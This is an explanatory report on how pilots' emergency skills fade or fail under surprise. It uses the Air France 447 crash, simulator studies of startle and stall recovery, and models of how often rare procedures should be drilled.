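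The automation was working, and the accident might not have happened if the crew had left it on. But the same pilot would have been in trouble if the autopilot had failed in poor weather. Supporters of more hand-flying accept a small extra risk on many flights to reduce a larger one on a few. None of these studies measured either risk well enough to show whether more hand-flying would make flying safer overall. In Casner's simulator, pilots strayed from their assigned speeds and altitudes less often on autopilot during arrival, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

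Pilots have their own reasons to leave the autopilot on. Some told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22", because flying by hand added to their workload and might take the aircraft outside its limits, while not doing so let their skills decay. Halldale reports that pilots also avoid hand-flying for fear of triggering alerts in airlines' flight-data monitoring systems. Pilots are unlikely to fly by hand much if their airline encourages it but treats every small deviation as a fault.

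What pilots practise also matters. Casner and colleagues think following the flight director by hand probably does too little to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp, because the system still calculates what they should do. Practice on raw data, without the flight director, would help more, but it also removes more of the support that prevents mistakes. Neither exercise teaches pilots to identify a false altimeter reading, which a simulator can reproduce safely. Even so, most participants in Halldale's survey thought simulator training alone was not enough.

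*Flying the Needles* suggests assigning long-haul pilots to short-haul flights as well, or moving them between the two more often. At the rates in the table, a long-haul first officer makes about 29 landings a year and a short-haul one almost 200. The extra landings would give long-haul pilots more handling practice during normal work, but not necessarily any practice at navigating without the computer or coping with false instrument readings.

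## Why did the crew of Air France 447 not carry out the unreliable-airspeed procedure?

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the pilots had unreliable speed readings for about a minute. Each of the three pilots had practised the procedure for this fault in a simulator in the previous 15 months, but none of them started it on the flight.

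The two co-pilots at the controls had never been taught some of the skills they most needed, according to the account of their training in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. Skill decay therefore cannot fully explain their response, although they had made only three landings between them in the previous 30 days.

### The last four and a half minutes

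The captain left for his rest break at about 2:02 UTC. The two co-pilots were then in charge of an Airbus A330 on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night, in cloud and light turbulence. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The monitoring pilot, in the left-hand seat, was 37 and had 6,547.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds had become inconsistent, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon afterwards. The aircraft began to roll to the right. The pilot flying moved his sidestick left and right, almost to its limits, and also pulled back. Within about ten seconds the nose rose from its cruise position of about 2.5 degrees above the horizon to 11 degrees. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute.

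The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. "We've lost the speeds," the monitoring pilot said at 2:10:16. He read out warning messages in no clear order, noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

A steep climb exchanges speed for height. If the engines do no more than balance drag, an aircraft that starts at speed v₁ and climbs a height h is left with speed v₂:

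v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)

In cruise, an A330 moves through the air at about 460 knots, or 237 metres a second. A climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) would slow it to about 195 metres a second, a loss of 18%. This would reduce a displayed speed of 275 knots by around 50 knots. In cruise, the stall warning sounds only about 40 knots below the normal speed, so the climb alone was enough to set it off. Flight 447 lost more speed than this, partly because its engines were at first producing less thrust than level flight required.

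A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, it had left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights in which it can fly under control.

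When the captain returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three pilots identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The right-hand one stayed wrong for longer, partly because the monitoring pilot, apparently trying to help, switched it to another source just as its original source was about to recover. The BEA's simulation showed that if the pilot flying had not touched his sidestick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and height would have changed little.

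### Alternate law

The A330's sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. In normal law, the computers limit how steeply the aircraft can pitch and bank, and prevent a stall by keeping the wings below the stalling angle, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

When the computers reject the speed readings, they switch to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections. The pilot still gets a stall warning, but the computers no longer prevent a stall.

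In the version of alternate law active on flight 447, moving the stick sideways worked the roll controls directly, while moving it forward or backward had almost the same effect as before. The pilot flying therefore had to make gentle corrections in roll and hardly any in pitch. He also did not have to pull harder to hold altitude as the aircraft slowed, so he could not feel the loss of speed through the stick.

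The monitoring pilot read out the change to alternate law. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have understood what this meant, and may have still believed that the aircraft could not stall.

### What the procedure required

Pilots can fly safely without a speed reading by setting a nose angle and an engine thrust that together give a suitable speed. The procedure began with steps pilots were to perform from memory: turning off the autopilot, flight directors and automatic thrust, then setting the thrust and the nose angle, which was 5 degrees in cruise. These steps would steady the aircraft while the crew looked up more exact values in a handbook and worked out which speed source was wrong.

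The unreliable-airspeed procedure's memory items, the steps pilots carry out without a checklist, applied only if the false readings put the flight in danger. In September 2008, after several cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise, Air France asked Airbus about parts of the procedure. Airbus replied that crews should follow it, but that the memory items did not apply in cruise because safety was not at risk there. On this advice, a crew in steady cruise would go straight to the written procedure. The crew of flight 447 did need the memory items once the nose was far too high, but they had to recognise the danger to know that.

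Air France had split the procedure into an emergency manoeuvre, done from memory, and a written checklist. If a crew skipped the manoeuvre, the checklist contained no reminder to turn off the automatic systems. The airline's rules required the captain to call for the manoeuvre by name, but he was on his break. He had implied that the pilot flying would stand in for him, so that pilot, who was struggling with the controls, was presumably also responsible for calling for the manoeuvre.

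The procedure's name may also have discouraged crews from using it. Air France called it "IAS douteuse", or doubtful airspeed. Some pilots who had met the same fault on other flights told investigators that they saw no use for an "unreliable airspeed" procedure, because they had no doubt the readings were wrong.

### What the pilots had practised

Each pilot had done one exercise on unreliable airspeed in an A330 simulator. The pilot flying did his four months before the accident, the monitoring pilot almost six months before, and the captain almost 15 months before. The captain had also done one on a smaller Airbus in 1997.

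| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Just after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Speed readings | All false in the same way | Inconsistent with each other |
| Warning messages | None | Many |
| Control law | Normal | Alternate |
| Stall warning | None | Two brief warnings, then 54 seconds without a break |
| Surprise | Little or none | Sudden, at night |

Air France chose this low-altitude scenario because a false speed reading is most dangerous when the crew has little height to spare. As a result, the pilots had practised the procedure without most of the signs they would see in cruise. They had learned to notice a subtle inconsistency between the instruments, but on flight 447 they faced a burst of alarms, none of which indicated the fault.

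### Had the skills faded?

The crew needed several skills, and the answer is different for each.

| Skill | The co-pilots' training | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the airspeed procedure | One exercise each, four and six months earlier | Possibly faded |
| Recognising in cruise that it applied | No exercise with these symptoms | Never practised |
| Flying by hand at high altitude | No practical training | Never taught |
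| Responding to a stall warning | Low-altitude exercises in 1998 and 2004 | Faded, or too narrow from the start |
| Recovering an airliner from a full stall | None | Never taught |

Going by the 2025 meta-analysis, four to six months is long enough to forget some of the procedure. But a crew that had forgotten only a few steps would probably have started the procedure and made mistakes. These pilots noticed within about 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, yet neither mentioned the procedure. The BEA suggests that they did not connect the loss with the procedure because the symptoms differed from those in the simulator.

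Lack of training is a better explanation than skill decay for how the pilot flying handled the aircraft. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude. In cruise, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in the angle at which the wing meets the air sets off the stall warning. Air France's manual devoted 38 pages to the physics of high-altitude flight, but reading about it is poor preparation for flying by hand at night with alarms sounding.

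The crew's general hand-flying skill may still have declined. In 2006 an internal Air France review found that the flying skills of long-haul pilots, and of those the airline had trained from scratch, were sometimes weak. The review was not about this crew, though, and could not distinguish skills that had faded from skills that had always been weak.

The response to a stall warning is the best candidate for skill decay. All pilots learn to recover from a stall in a light aircraft. The co-pilots also covered the approach to a stall when they trained for the Airbus A320, the monitoring pilot in 1998 and the pilot flying in 2004. Their later training for the A330 dealt only with its differences from aircraft they already flew, and their regular refresher sessions did not include stalls. The monitoring pilot had therefore gone about ten and a half years without this training, and the pilot flying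 nearly five. Both intervals are far longer than the gaps on which Tatel based the estimates of skill loss.

According to the BEA, the safety system relied on pilots to still recognise an approaching stall and remember what to do, despite hardly ever meeting one. Airbus's training manual described training in recovery from unusual attitudes as superfluous because the aircraft had protections against them, but flight 447 lost those protections.

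The response to the stall warning may have had causes other than skill decay. The stall exercises in training took place at about 10,000 feet, and the pilots knew the warning was coming. Full thrust helps much more at low altitude than near an aircraft's ceiling. The pilot flying applied full thrust, and the BEA suggests he may also have remembered a nose angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off. If so, he had retained part of his training but applied it in the wrong situation. Most of the pilots in Casner's simulator tests lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but they were not near the top of the flight envelope.

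The co-pilots had never practised recovering from a full stall in an airliner, so that skill could not have decayed. Simulators were realistic only up to the approach to a stall, because manufacturers had no flight data beyond that point. By about 2:12 the wings were meeting the air at an angle of around 40 degrees. The BEA thought that only a crew with a very clear understanding of the situation might have recovered from there.

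The dates and titles of training sessions do not show how well the co-pilots performed in them, so nobody can measure how much skill they had lost.

### Thirteen crews who did not use the procedure either

The BEA studied 13 other events in which A330s, or the closely related A340s, lost reliable speed readings in cruise, as Air France 447 did. Five airlines operated these flights, and Air France operated four of them. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft went into alternate law, one of them only temporarily. Nine crews had stall warnings.

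Neither the flight data nor the pilots' accounts showed that any of the 13 crews had carried out the memory items or the rest of the procedure. The flight directors reappeared on the displays, so the crews had evidently not turned them off. Where the automatic thrust control had disconnected, crews often left the thrust locked for a long time instead of setting the recommended value. No crew tried to set the nose at 5 degrees. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed.

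All 13 aircraft stayed within the flight envelope. The pilots held roughly their cruising attitude or descended. Apart from some deliberate descents, the aircraft's altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

The investigators also compared reports and statements from a partly different set of 17 events. Crews seldom used the procedure in these events. Pilots said the situation was hard to analyse, and some had trouble choosing a procedure with so many warnings.

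The procedure therefore hardly worked as a safeguard in cruise. If the 13 events were a random sample, the true share of crews who would carry it out could be as high as about 25%, which would still be poor for an emergency procedure. The sample was not random, because the BEA could study only events with enough data, but this seems unlikely to have excluded mainly the crews who followed the procedure.

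The omission on flight 447 was therefore normal and does not by itself explain the crash, which followed from nose-up inputs that most other crews did not make. The procedure could still have saved the aircraft, because it would have given the pilot flying a specific nose angle to hold and removed the flight directors from his display. His colleague told him to go down but never specified an angle.

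Thirteen safe outcomes do not show that crews could manage without the procedure. If each event carried a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of 13 safe outcomes in a row would be:

0.9¹³ ≈ 25%

At least one other crew came close to the same mistake. In 2003, after ice blocked the probes of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as it would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees above the horizon and the stall warning sounded several times. Unlike the pilot of flight 447, they pushed the nose down firmly each time, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA did not include this event among the 13 cases because it had no report from the crew.

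Air France had some warning before the accident, as its long-haul Airbus crews reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of them with stall warnings. In autumn 2008 the airline decided that these events did not immediately affect safety, partly because the pilots had not suggested an urgent risk in their reports. In November it sent pilots a bulletin about the events, but did not repeat the procedure in it or explain when to use it.

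In March 2009, the European Aviation Safety Agency decided not to make airlines replace the pitot probes. In judging how serious a probe failure would be, it assumed that crews had basic handling skills and the training to apply the relevant procedure. Crews' actual behaviour gave little support to the assumption about training. Air France decided to fit newer probes anyway, and the first batch arrived six days before the crash, but Flight 447 still had the old ones.

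### Why this crew lost control

Surprise affected the other crews too, so it cannot fully explain why this one lost control, but it can explain the first abrupt pull on the stick. The pilot flying had been worried about the weather ahead and wanted to climb above the cloud, and the BEA thinks this tension made his reaction stronger. The investigators found it harder to explain why he kept the nose up. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or acting half-consciously on his earlier plan to climb.

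The flight director may have encouraged the pilot flying to keep pulling up. Its bars vanished at 2:10:08 and returned at 2:10:17, after he had started to pull up, so they did not cause the first pull. From 2:10:26 their target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, which was close to what the aircraft was already doing. When the stall warning began at 2:10:51, their target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The pilot flying then kept the nose close to the bars and on average slightly above them.

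The bars also reappeared in the 13 similar events, but those crews had not started a steep climb. On flight 447, the display seems to have reinforced a mistake the pilot had already made.

The pilot flying may also have thought that the aircraft was going too fast. One of the messages in front of him gave a maximum speed but no minimum. At 2:10:47 he reduced the thrust, and almost a minute into the continuous stall warning he said he had the impression they "have speed". He then reduced the thrust again and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

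The pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast because of his training. Skill decay would not explain this belief. Pilots learned that flying too fast could also cause a stall and violent shaking, although the A330 had never shaken that way, even in test flights. When the aircraft began to shake as it approached the stall, the pilot flying may have taken the shaking as a sign of excessive speed.

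Pilots had made this mistake before. In 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 with iced-up probes saw a very high speed reading, mistook the stall warning for high-speed shaking, tried to slow down and stalled. US investigators then recommended reminding pilots to rely on the nose angle when speed readings are unreliable, so airlines and manufacturers had 35 years before flight 447 to learn its central lesson.

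The design of the stall warning made matters worse, mainly later on. To prevent false alarms, the computers ignored the sensors it depended on when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. About a minute and 40 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the measured speeds became so low that the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action appeared to set it off.

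This flaw cannot explain why the crew did not begin the procedure, or why they did not react correctly during the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning. But ice had also cut short the two brief stall warnings at the start, which may have made the alarm seem unreliable. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude had also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The other crews heard stall warnings too, and many thought the warnings were inconsistent with the situation.

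Better teamwork might have saved the flight even without the procedure. The captain had not told the co-pilots together who was in charge, and his stand-in was the less experienced of the two. Air France gave co-pilots no specific training in standing in for the captain. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb, and the BEA thought his instructions to descend would have been enough in the short term. When the nose came down a little, he seems to have assumed that his colleague was correcting the problem. He went back to the instruments and then called the captain repeatedly.

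Neither co-pilot said what he was trying to make the aircraft do, and they could not easily see each other's sidestick movements. At 2:11:37, after the aircraft had stalled, the monitoring pilot took control, but his colleague took it back almost at once without saying so.

The captain might have helped if he had been present from the start, because he could have called for the emergency manoeuvre while one co-pilot flew and the other read the messages. But the other crews' record suggests he probably would not have called for it. A simple instruction to hold the nose at a given angle would have been more useful than a complete diagnosis.

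### The court rulings

French courts have reached opposite conclusions about Air France's and Airbus's responsibility for the accident. In April 2023 a lower court cleared both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The court found that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but that these had no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

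The Paris appeals court overturned that ruling on 21 May 2026 and convicted both companies. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026) and gave each the maximum fine of €225,000.

The wording contrasts with the BEA's account, which includes the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall in the chain of events. The two are compatible because the investigators' task was to improve safety, not to assign blame, and a court can hold others responsible for pilots' fatal mistakes. The verdict does not establish how much the pilots' skills had faded.

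Airbus and Air France have repeatedly denied the manslaughter charges (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). After the guilty verdict, Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court (France 24, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026), and Air France also announced an appeal (Statement, *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash*, 2026).

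## Why do people fail at procedures they performed well in training?

A person can still have a skill and not use it in an emergency. This may have happened on Air France 447, whose pilots had all practised the airspeed procedure. Nobody can check after a crash whether the crew could have carried out the procedure on request, but researchers can use a simulator to test the same people both on request and in a simulated emergency.

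### Four stages of a response

To respond to an emergency, a person has to notice that something is wrong, recognise which emergency it is, recall the procedure and carry it out. An announced drill tests only part of this. The table uses an engine failure during take-off as an example.

| Stage | In a real emergency | In an announced drill |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The aircraft starts to swing to one side | The instructor has said that something will go wrong |
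| Recognising | The pilot works out that an engine has failed and a tyre has not burst | The instructor has named the failure |
| Recalling | The pilot remembers the steps unprompted | The name of the failure acts as a prompt |
| Doing | The pilot carries out the steps | The pilot carries out the steps |

Suppose that 95% of crews would notice a certain failure, 70% of those would recognise it, 90% of those would recall the procedure, and 95% of those would carry it out correctly. (These figures are invented.) The announced drill tests only the last two stages:

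0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

A real emergency involves all four:

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 57%

If refresher training raised recall to 100%, success in the real emergency would rise to 63%. Raising recognition from 70% to 90% instead would bring success to 73%. The pass rate in the drill would stay at 86%, however, so an employer who looked only at drill results would see no benefit from training recognition.

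People sometimes recognise an emergency but still fail to respond correctly. In Casner's Boeing 747 simulator study, nearly all the pilots worked out that their airspeed readings were false, but most did not add power at the first stall warning.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In an earlier experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 working 747 pilots emergencies that airlines routinely use in training. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists them as a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised. When the same emergencies came in ways they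 had not met before, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors.

Skill decay is a poor explanation for this, because the same pilots could still carry out the procedures. But the experiment changed two things at once, making the emergencies less predictable and making them look different from the ones in training. Some pilots may have been surprised, while others may have been calm but unable to match what they saw to anything they had practised.

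Geven thought people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its various forms, and that standard drills don't teach this. NASA's slides *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit* likewise distinguish skills that have atrophied from general skills that pilots never really acquired, and note that airlines practise each abnormal event using a single example. On this view, the pilots had learned the response without learning to recognise when to use it.

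### The same stall, with and without warning

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, kept the emergency the same and changed only what pilots expected. Twenty airline pilots had a briefing on stall recovery and then practised recovering from eight simulated upsets, four of them stalls. They repeated the last stall until they recovered correctly.

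Each pilot then faced another stall scenario twice, once announced and once as a surprise. Both times, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator secretly adjusted the trim to push the nose up. Before the announced stall, the researchers told the pilot that it was coming and when. Before the surprise stall, the pilot believed that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of motion, had begun. Just as that stall started, the researchers asked for a motion sickness rating from a scale beside the throttles, so that the pilot looked away from the instruments. Some pilots had the surprise stall first, and others had the announced one first.

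| Part of the recovery | Announced | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic thrust first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded to stall warnings in time and did not set them off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, pilots met 2.3 of the four criteria when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. No pilot did better when surprised, and the average time before the first response doubled from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds.

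The pilots had practised stall recovery earlier in the same session, so months of disuse cannot explain the difference, but the distraction explains some of it. A pilot who is looking at a sickness scale will respond late even if the stall causes no confusion. The simulated aircraft also tended to drop one wing if the stall continued, so a late pilot was more likely to have to level the wings. Anyone who did this forcefully within two seconds of lowering the nose failed the second criterion. Part of the fall from 16 pilots to 6 may therefore come from the two seconds lost before they responded. The pilots considered the distraction realistic.

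Every pilot recovered without a dangerous loss of height, though they lost an average of about 185 feet more in the surprise stall than in the announced one. Many had not mastered the procedure even when they knew a stall was coming, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would be less affected by surprise.

### Startle, surprise and stress

Startle is the body's brief reaction to something sudden, such as a loud bang. Diarra and colleagues report that facial muscles react within about 14 milliseconds. Startle may impair simple movements for up to 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10. It can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds, which is about how long Air France 447 took to leave its flight envelope.

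Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happens. It can occur without startle, as when an instrument slowly drifts from the true reading. Startle can also occur without surprise, since a person expecting a loud bang may still flinch at it.

Landman and colleagues explain the effect of surprise in terms of "frames", the mental pictures people use to interpret a situation. People attach knowledge and procedures to each frame, so a pilot who thinks the task is to judge an illusion has to replace that frame before the stall procedure comes to mind. One participant said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

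Stress makes the switch harder. If a threat continues after the startle, the body releases adrenaline and cortisol, and attention tends to shift from the person's task to whatever is most noticeable, which may be a loud but minor alarm. People may then overlook the instrument that would explain the problem, or fail to remember the right procedure. According to a study for Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, pilots can abandon even well-learned procedures in favour of whatever comes to mind first.

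In the stall experiment, surprise seems to have mattered more than fear. Pilots' average surprise rating rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, and their startle rating from 1.2 to 4.3. Their anxiety ratings and the rise in their heart rates did not differ significantly between the two stalls.

A newer experiment points towards startle instead. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight short scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and two normal flights. They also listened to numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. They answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no measurable effect of its own.

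At that rate, a pilot who was as startled as the scale allows would answer about 0.2 seconds later than one who was not startled at all. The engine failure slowed answers slightly more, by 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but pilots answered about as quickly after it as they did during a normal take-off. Controlling a damaged aircraft evidently took more of their attention than a fright that required no action.

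This does not overturn the stall result, because sorting odd numbers from even ones is very different from working out why an aircraft is falling. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have been puzzling enough for surprise to have a visible effect. The startle result is also only a correlation, and because the pilots rated their reactions after each flight, those who had noticed themselves struggling may have remembered being more startled.

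Other studies of startle have produced conflicting results. Landman and colleagues report that pilots in *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* responded more slowly when a startling stimulus accompanied an event. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 laboratory study in which startle temporarily disrupted thinking, and another from the same year in which it did no harm and slightly improved performance on demanding tasks. People may recover quickly in a laboratory because they have nothing to fear and only one task to do.

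### Why people doubt a rare alarm

An alarm ought to help with recognition, but people often have good reason to doubt it. Suppose a chemical plant has a serious gas leak once in ten years, and its detector gives four false alarms a year. Over ten years there will be 40 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is:

1 / 41 ≈ 2.4%

An operator who assumes that every alarm is false will be right almost 98% of the time. Experience will strengthen this habit until a real leak occurs. A more sensitive detector may make the problem worse if it also gives more false alarms.

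Alarms can also seem harmless when they are mostly genuine. Australia's transport safety investigator reviewed 245 reports of stall warnings and problems with stall warning systems over five years. About 70% of the warnings were genuine, but none of the events ended in a stall. Almost all were brief, and the crews responded promptly and effectively. There is little sign in these reports that pilots generally ignore stall warnings, but pilots are likely to associate the warning with a momentary problem that is easily fixed, unlike the one on Air France 447, which continued for almost a minute.

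### Practice with varied failures

Pilots in simulator training can often guess what is about to happen, according to an Inside Science article on Landman's research. Landman and several of the same colleagues therefore tested whether less predictable practice would help. They divided 20 airline pilots into two equal groups, mostly at random, and had each pilot fly 14 short practice runs in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. In every run, either an engine or the rudder failed.

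One group knew what would fail and practised each kind of failure repeatedly before moving on to the next. The other group practised the kinds in mixed order, with changes in the wind, the timing and the side affected. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong. Both groups flew for about half an hour.

In the main test, the right engine gradually lost power after the start of take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to avoid combining low speed with high power, which would make the aircraft roll out of control. They had practised coping with uneven thrust, but neither group had practised this landing.

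Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Even with such small groups, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both groups also faced a surprise unrelated to the practice, an airspeed indicator whose reading kept falling, and their responses did not differ significantly. Varied practice had apparently improved pilots' understanding of how the aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, but there was no sign that it had made them better at handling surprises in general.

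The researchers mixed the failures, varied the details and withheld the warning all at once, so the experiment cannot show which changes produced the benefit. The test also followed soon after the practice, so the benefit might not last until a real emergency several months later.

### Do people in a simulator always expect trouble?

Pilots who enter a simulator may expect something to go wrong, in which case all these experiments underestimate how badly surprise affects people on an ordinary flight. Landman and colleagues criticised the 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams for not reporting any check on whether the pilots were surprised.

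The deception seems to have worked. All 20 pilots said they had not expected an upset at that point, and some said that the supposed new phase of the experiment had taken them out of "performance mode". Even pilots who expect trouble can evidently be surprised by a particular failure and its timing. The pilots in the 2026 experiment heard definitions of startle and surprise beforehand, but they still gave the six abnormal events average surprise ratings of between 3.4 and 4.3 out of 5, compared with less than 2 for the normal flights.

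A simulator reproduces fear less well, since the pilots know that they will not die. This again suggests that real emergencies are harder. But the experiments may also exaggerate the problem, because Landman's pilots flew alone, with no colleague to notice the falling airspeed, and had been led to believe that the demanding part was over. It is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate the problem overall.

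Evidence from real flights avoids that objection but is hard to interpret. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* states that surprise made the outcome worse in over 70% of the accidents reviewed. However, almost any accident surprises the crew, and reviewers who know how a flight ended may easily blame surprise for it. Diarra and colleagues found 4,361 reports mentioning surprise in a US aviation incident database, and note that surprise in flight usually does not affect the outcome.

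### Does surprise matter more than decay?

The stall experiment shows that surprise can impair performance even very soon after practice. To find out whether surprise does more harm than skill decay, researchers would have to vary both the retention interval and whether people expect the emergency.

Neither Landman's stall experiment nor the one by Casner, Geven and Williams did this. Landman and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Ledegang and Groen in which pilots had trouble recovering from a stall without a refresher beforehand, but it did not test their reaction to a surprising event. Together, the studies cover three of the four combinations:

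| | Event expected | Event unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Practised the same day | Landman's announced stall | Landman's surprise stall |
| No recent refresher | Ledegang and Groen | Most real emergencies |

The false instrument readings in Casner's 747 simulator probably fall under the last of the four conditions, but those pilots did not face the same failures under any of the other three.

A rough comparison of effect sizes does not settle the matter either. In the stall experiment, surprise worsened the four parts of the recovery by between 0.6 and 1.2 standard deviations, similar to the loss of about one standard deviation that the meta-analyses suggest for a year without practice. However, the surprise figures come from 20 pilots doing one task while distracted, and the decay figures are averages over very different tasks. There is no pooled estimate for surprise. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues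 (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, considered a formal meta-analysis of that research impossible.

This evidence does not establish whether surprise or skill decay matters more, and the two may not be separate causes. Someone who has not practised for a year may have forgotten the signs of an emergency as well as the steps, and will then be surprised by events that a recently trained person would have recognised.

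The combined effect could also be worse than either effect suggests by itself. Suppose that 90% of a crew can do a drill when it is recent and announced, 60% when it is recent but a surprise, and 70% when it is announced after a year. If surprise and delay each reduce success by the same proportion whatever the other is, the share who would succeed in a surprise emergency after a year is:

0.90 × (0.60 / 0.90) × (0.70 / 0.90) ≈ 47%

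If surprise impairs a faded skill more than a fresh one, the true figure would be even lower, but the employer's annual announced drill would still show 70%.

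## How often, and in what form, should a rare procedure be practised?

Suppose a chemical plant drills a procedure every T months, and its operators fall below the required standard t months after each drill. If emergencies arrive at random, the share that find an operator below standard is:

share below standard = 1 − t/T

(If T is no longer than t, the share is zero.) For operators who stay up to standard for six months:

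| Time between drills | Emergencies that find the operator below standard |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 75% |
| 12 months | 50% |
| 6 months | None |

Each drill maintains competence for six months. Going from one drill in two years to two, three and then four reduces the share of time without competence by 25 percentage points each time. A fifth adds nothing because four already cover the full two years.

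The formula assumes that every drill brings operators back up to standard, that they get no practice between drills, and that they all stay up to standard for exactly six months. It also assumes that the timing of emergencies is unrelated to the timing of drills, which would be wrong if most leaks happened during the spring restart and the drill was always in autumn. An operator slightly below standard may also still cope with an emergency.

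The time t that a skill takes to fall below standard is often very uncertain. *Perfecting practice*, the plan for a trial of emergency airway training, cites decay times of between two weeks and 14 months for procedures such as cricothyroidotomy and advanced life support. With an annual drill, operators would be below standard in 96% of emergencies if t were two weeks, and in none if it were 14 months. An employer can get a better estimate by retesting its own staff.

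An average can also mislead. If half the operators stay up to standard for three months after a drill and the other half for nine, the average is still six months, but with a drill every six months the first group is below standard half the time. The operator would then be below standard in a quarter of emergencies, compared with none in the table.

Staggering the drills may help without adding more of them. Suppose two operators share a shift, train once a year and stay up to standard for six months. If they train on the same day, both are below standard for half the year. If they train six months apart, one of them is always up to standard. This works only if one person can carry out the procedure or talk the other through it.

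### Practising past the first success

An employer can also try to make the effects of each session last longer. The simplest way is overlearning, which means practising beyond the first correct performance. Schendel and Hagman (1980), in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over Prolonged Retention Intervals*, tested it on 38 US Army reservists who learned to take apart and reassemble a machine gun. One group stopped after a single perfect run. Those in a second group immediately did as many extra runs as they had needed to get there, and a third group did the same number of extra runs four weeks later.

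| Extra practice | Average errors on first attempt after 8 weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Straight away | 2.2 |
| After 4 weeks | 2.7 |

The reservists typically needed about 30 minutes to reach a perfect run, and the immediate extra practice took another 15 to 20. This extra practice was at least as useful as a separate refresher, and it protected people sooner. When the third group returned after four weeks, they averaged 5.3 errors before their extra practice. In an emergency that week, they would have been almost as rusty as the first group was at eight weeks. Schendel and Hagman suggest holding half as many refresher sessions and doubling the practice in each, at least for tasks that are not dangerous or tiring.

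That advice goes further than the evidence. The groups had only 10 to 14 people each, and nobody returned after more than eight weeks. *Effect of Overlearning on Retention* (Driskell, Willis and Copper, 1992) pooled the earlier research and found a moderate benefit that depended partly on the length of the gap between learning and testing. *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues, 2005) reports that none of the 11 studies of mental tasks in that meta-analysis had a gap of more than four weeks.

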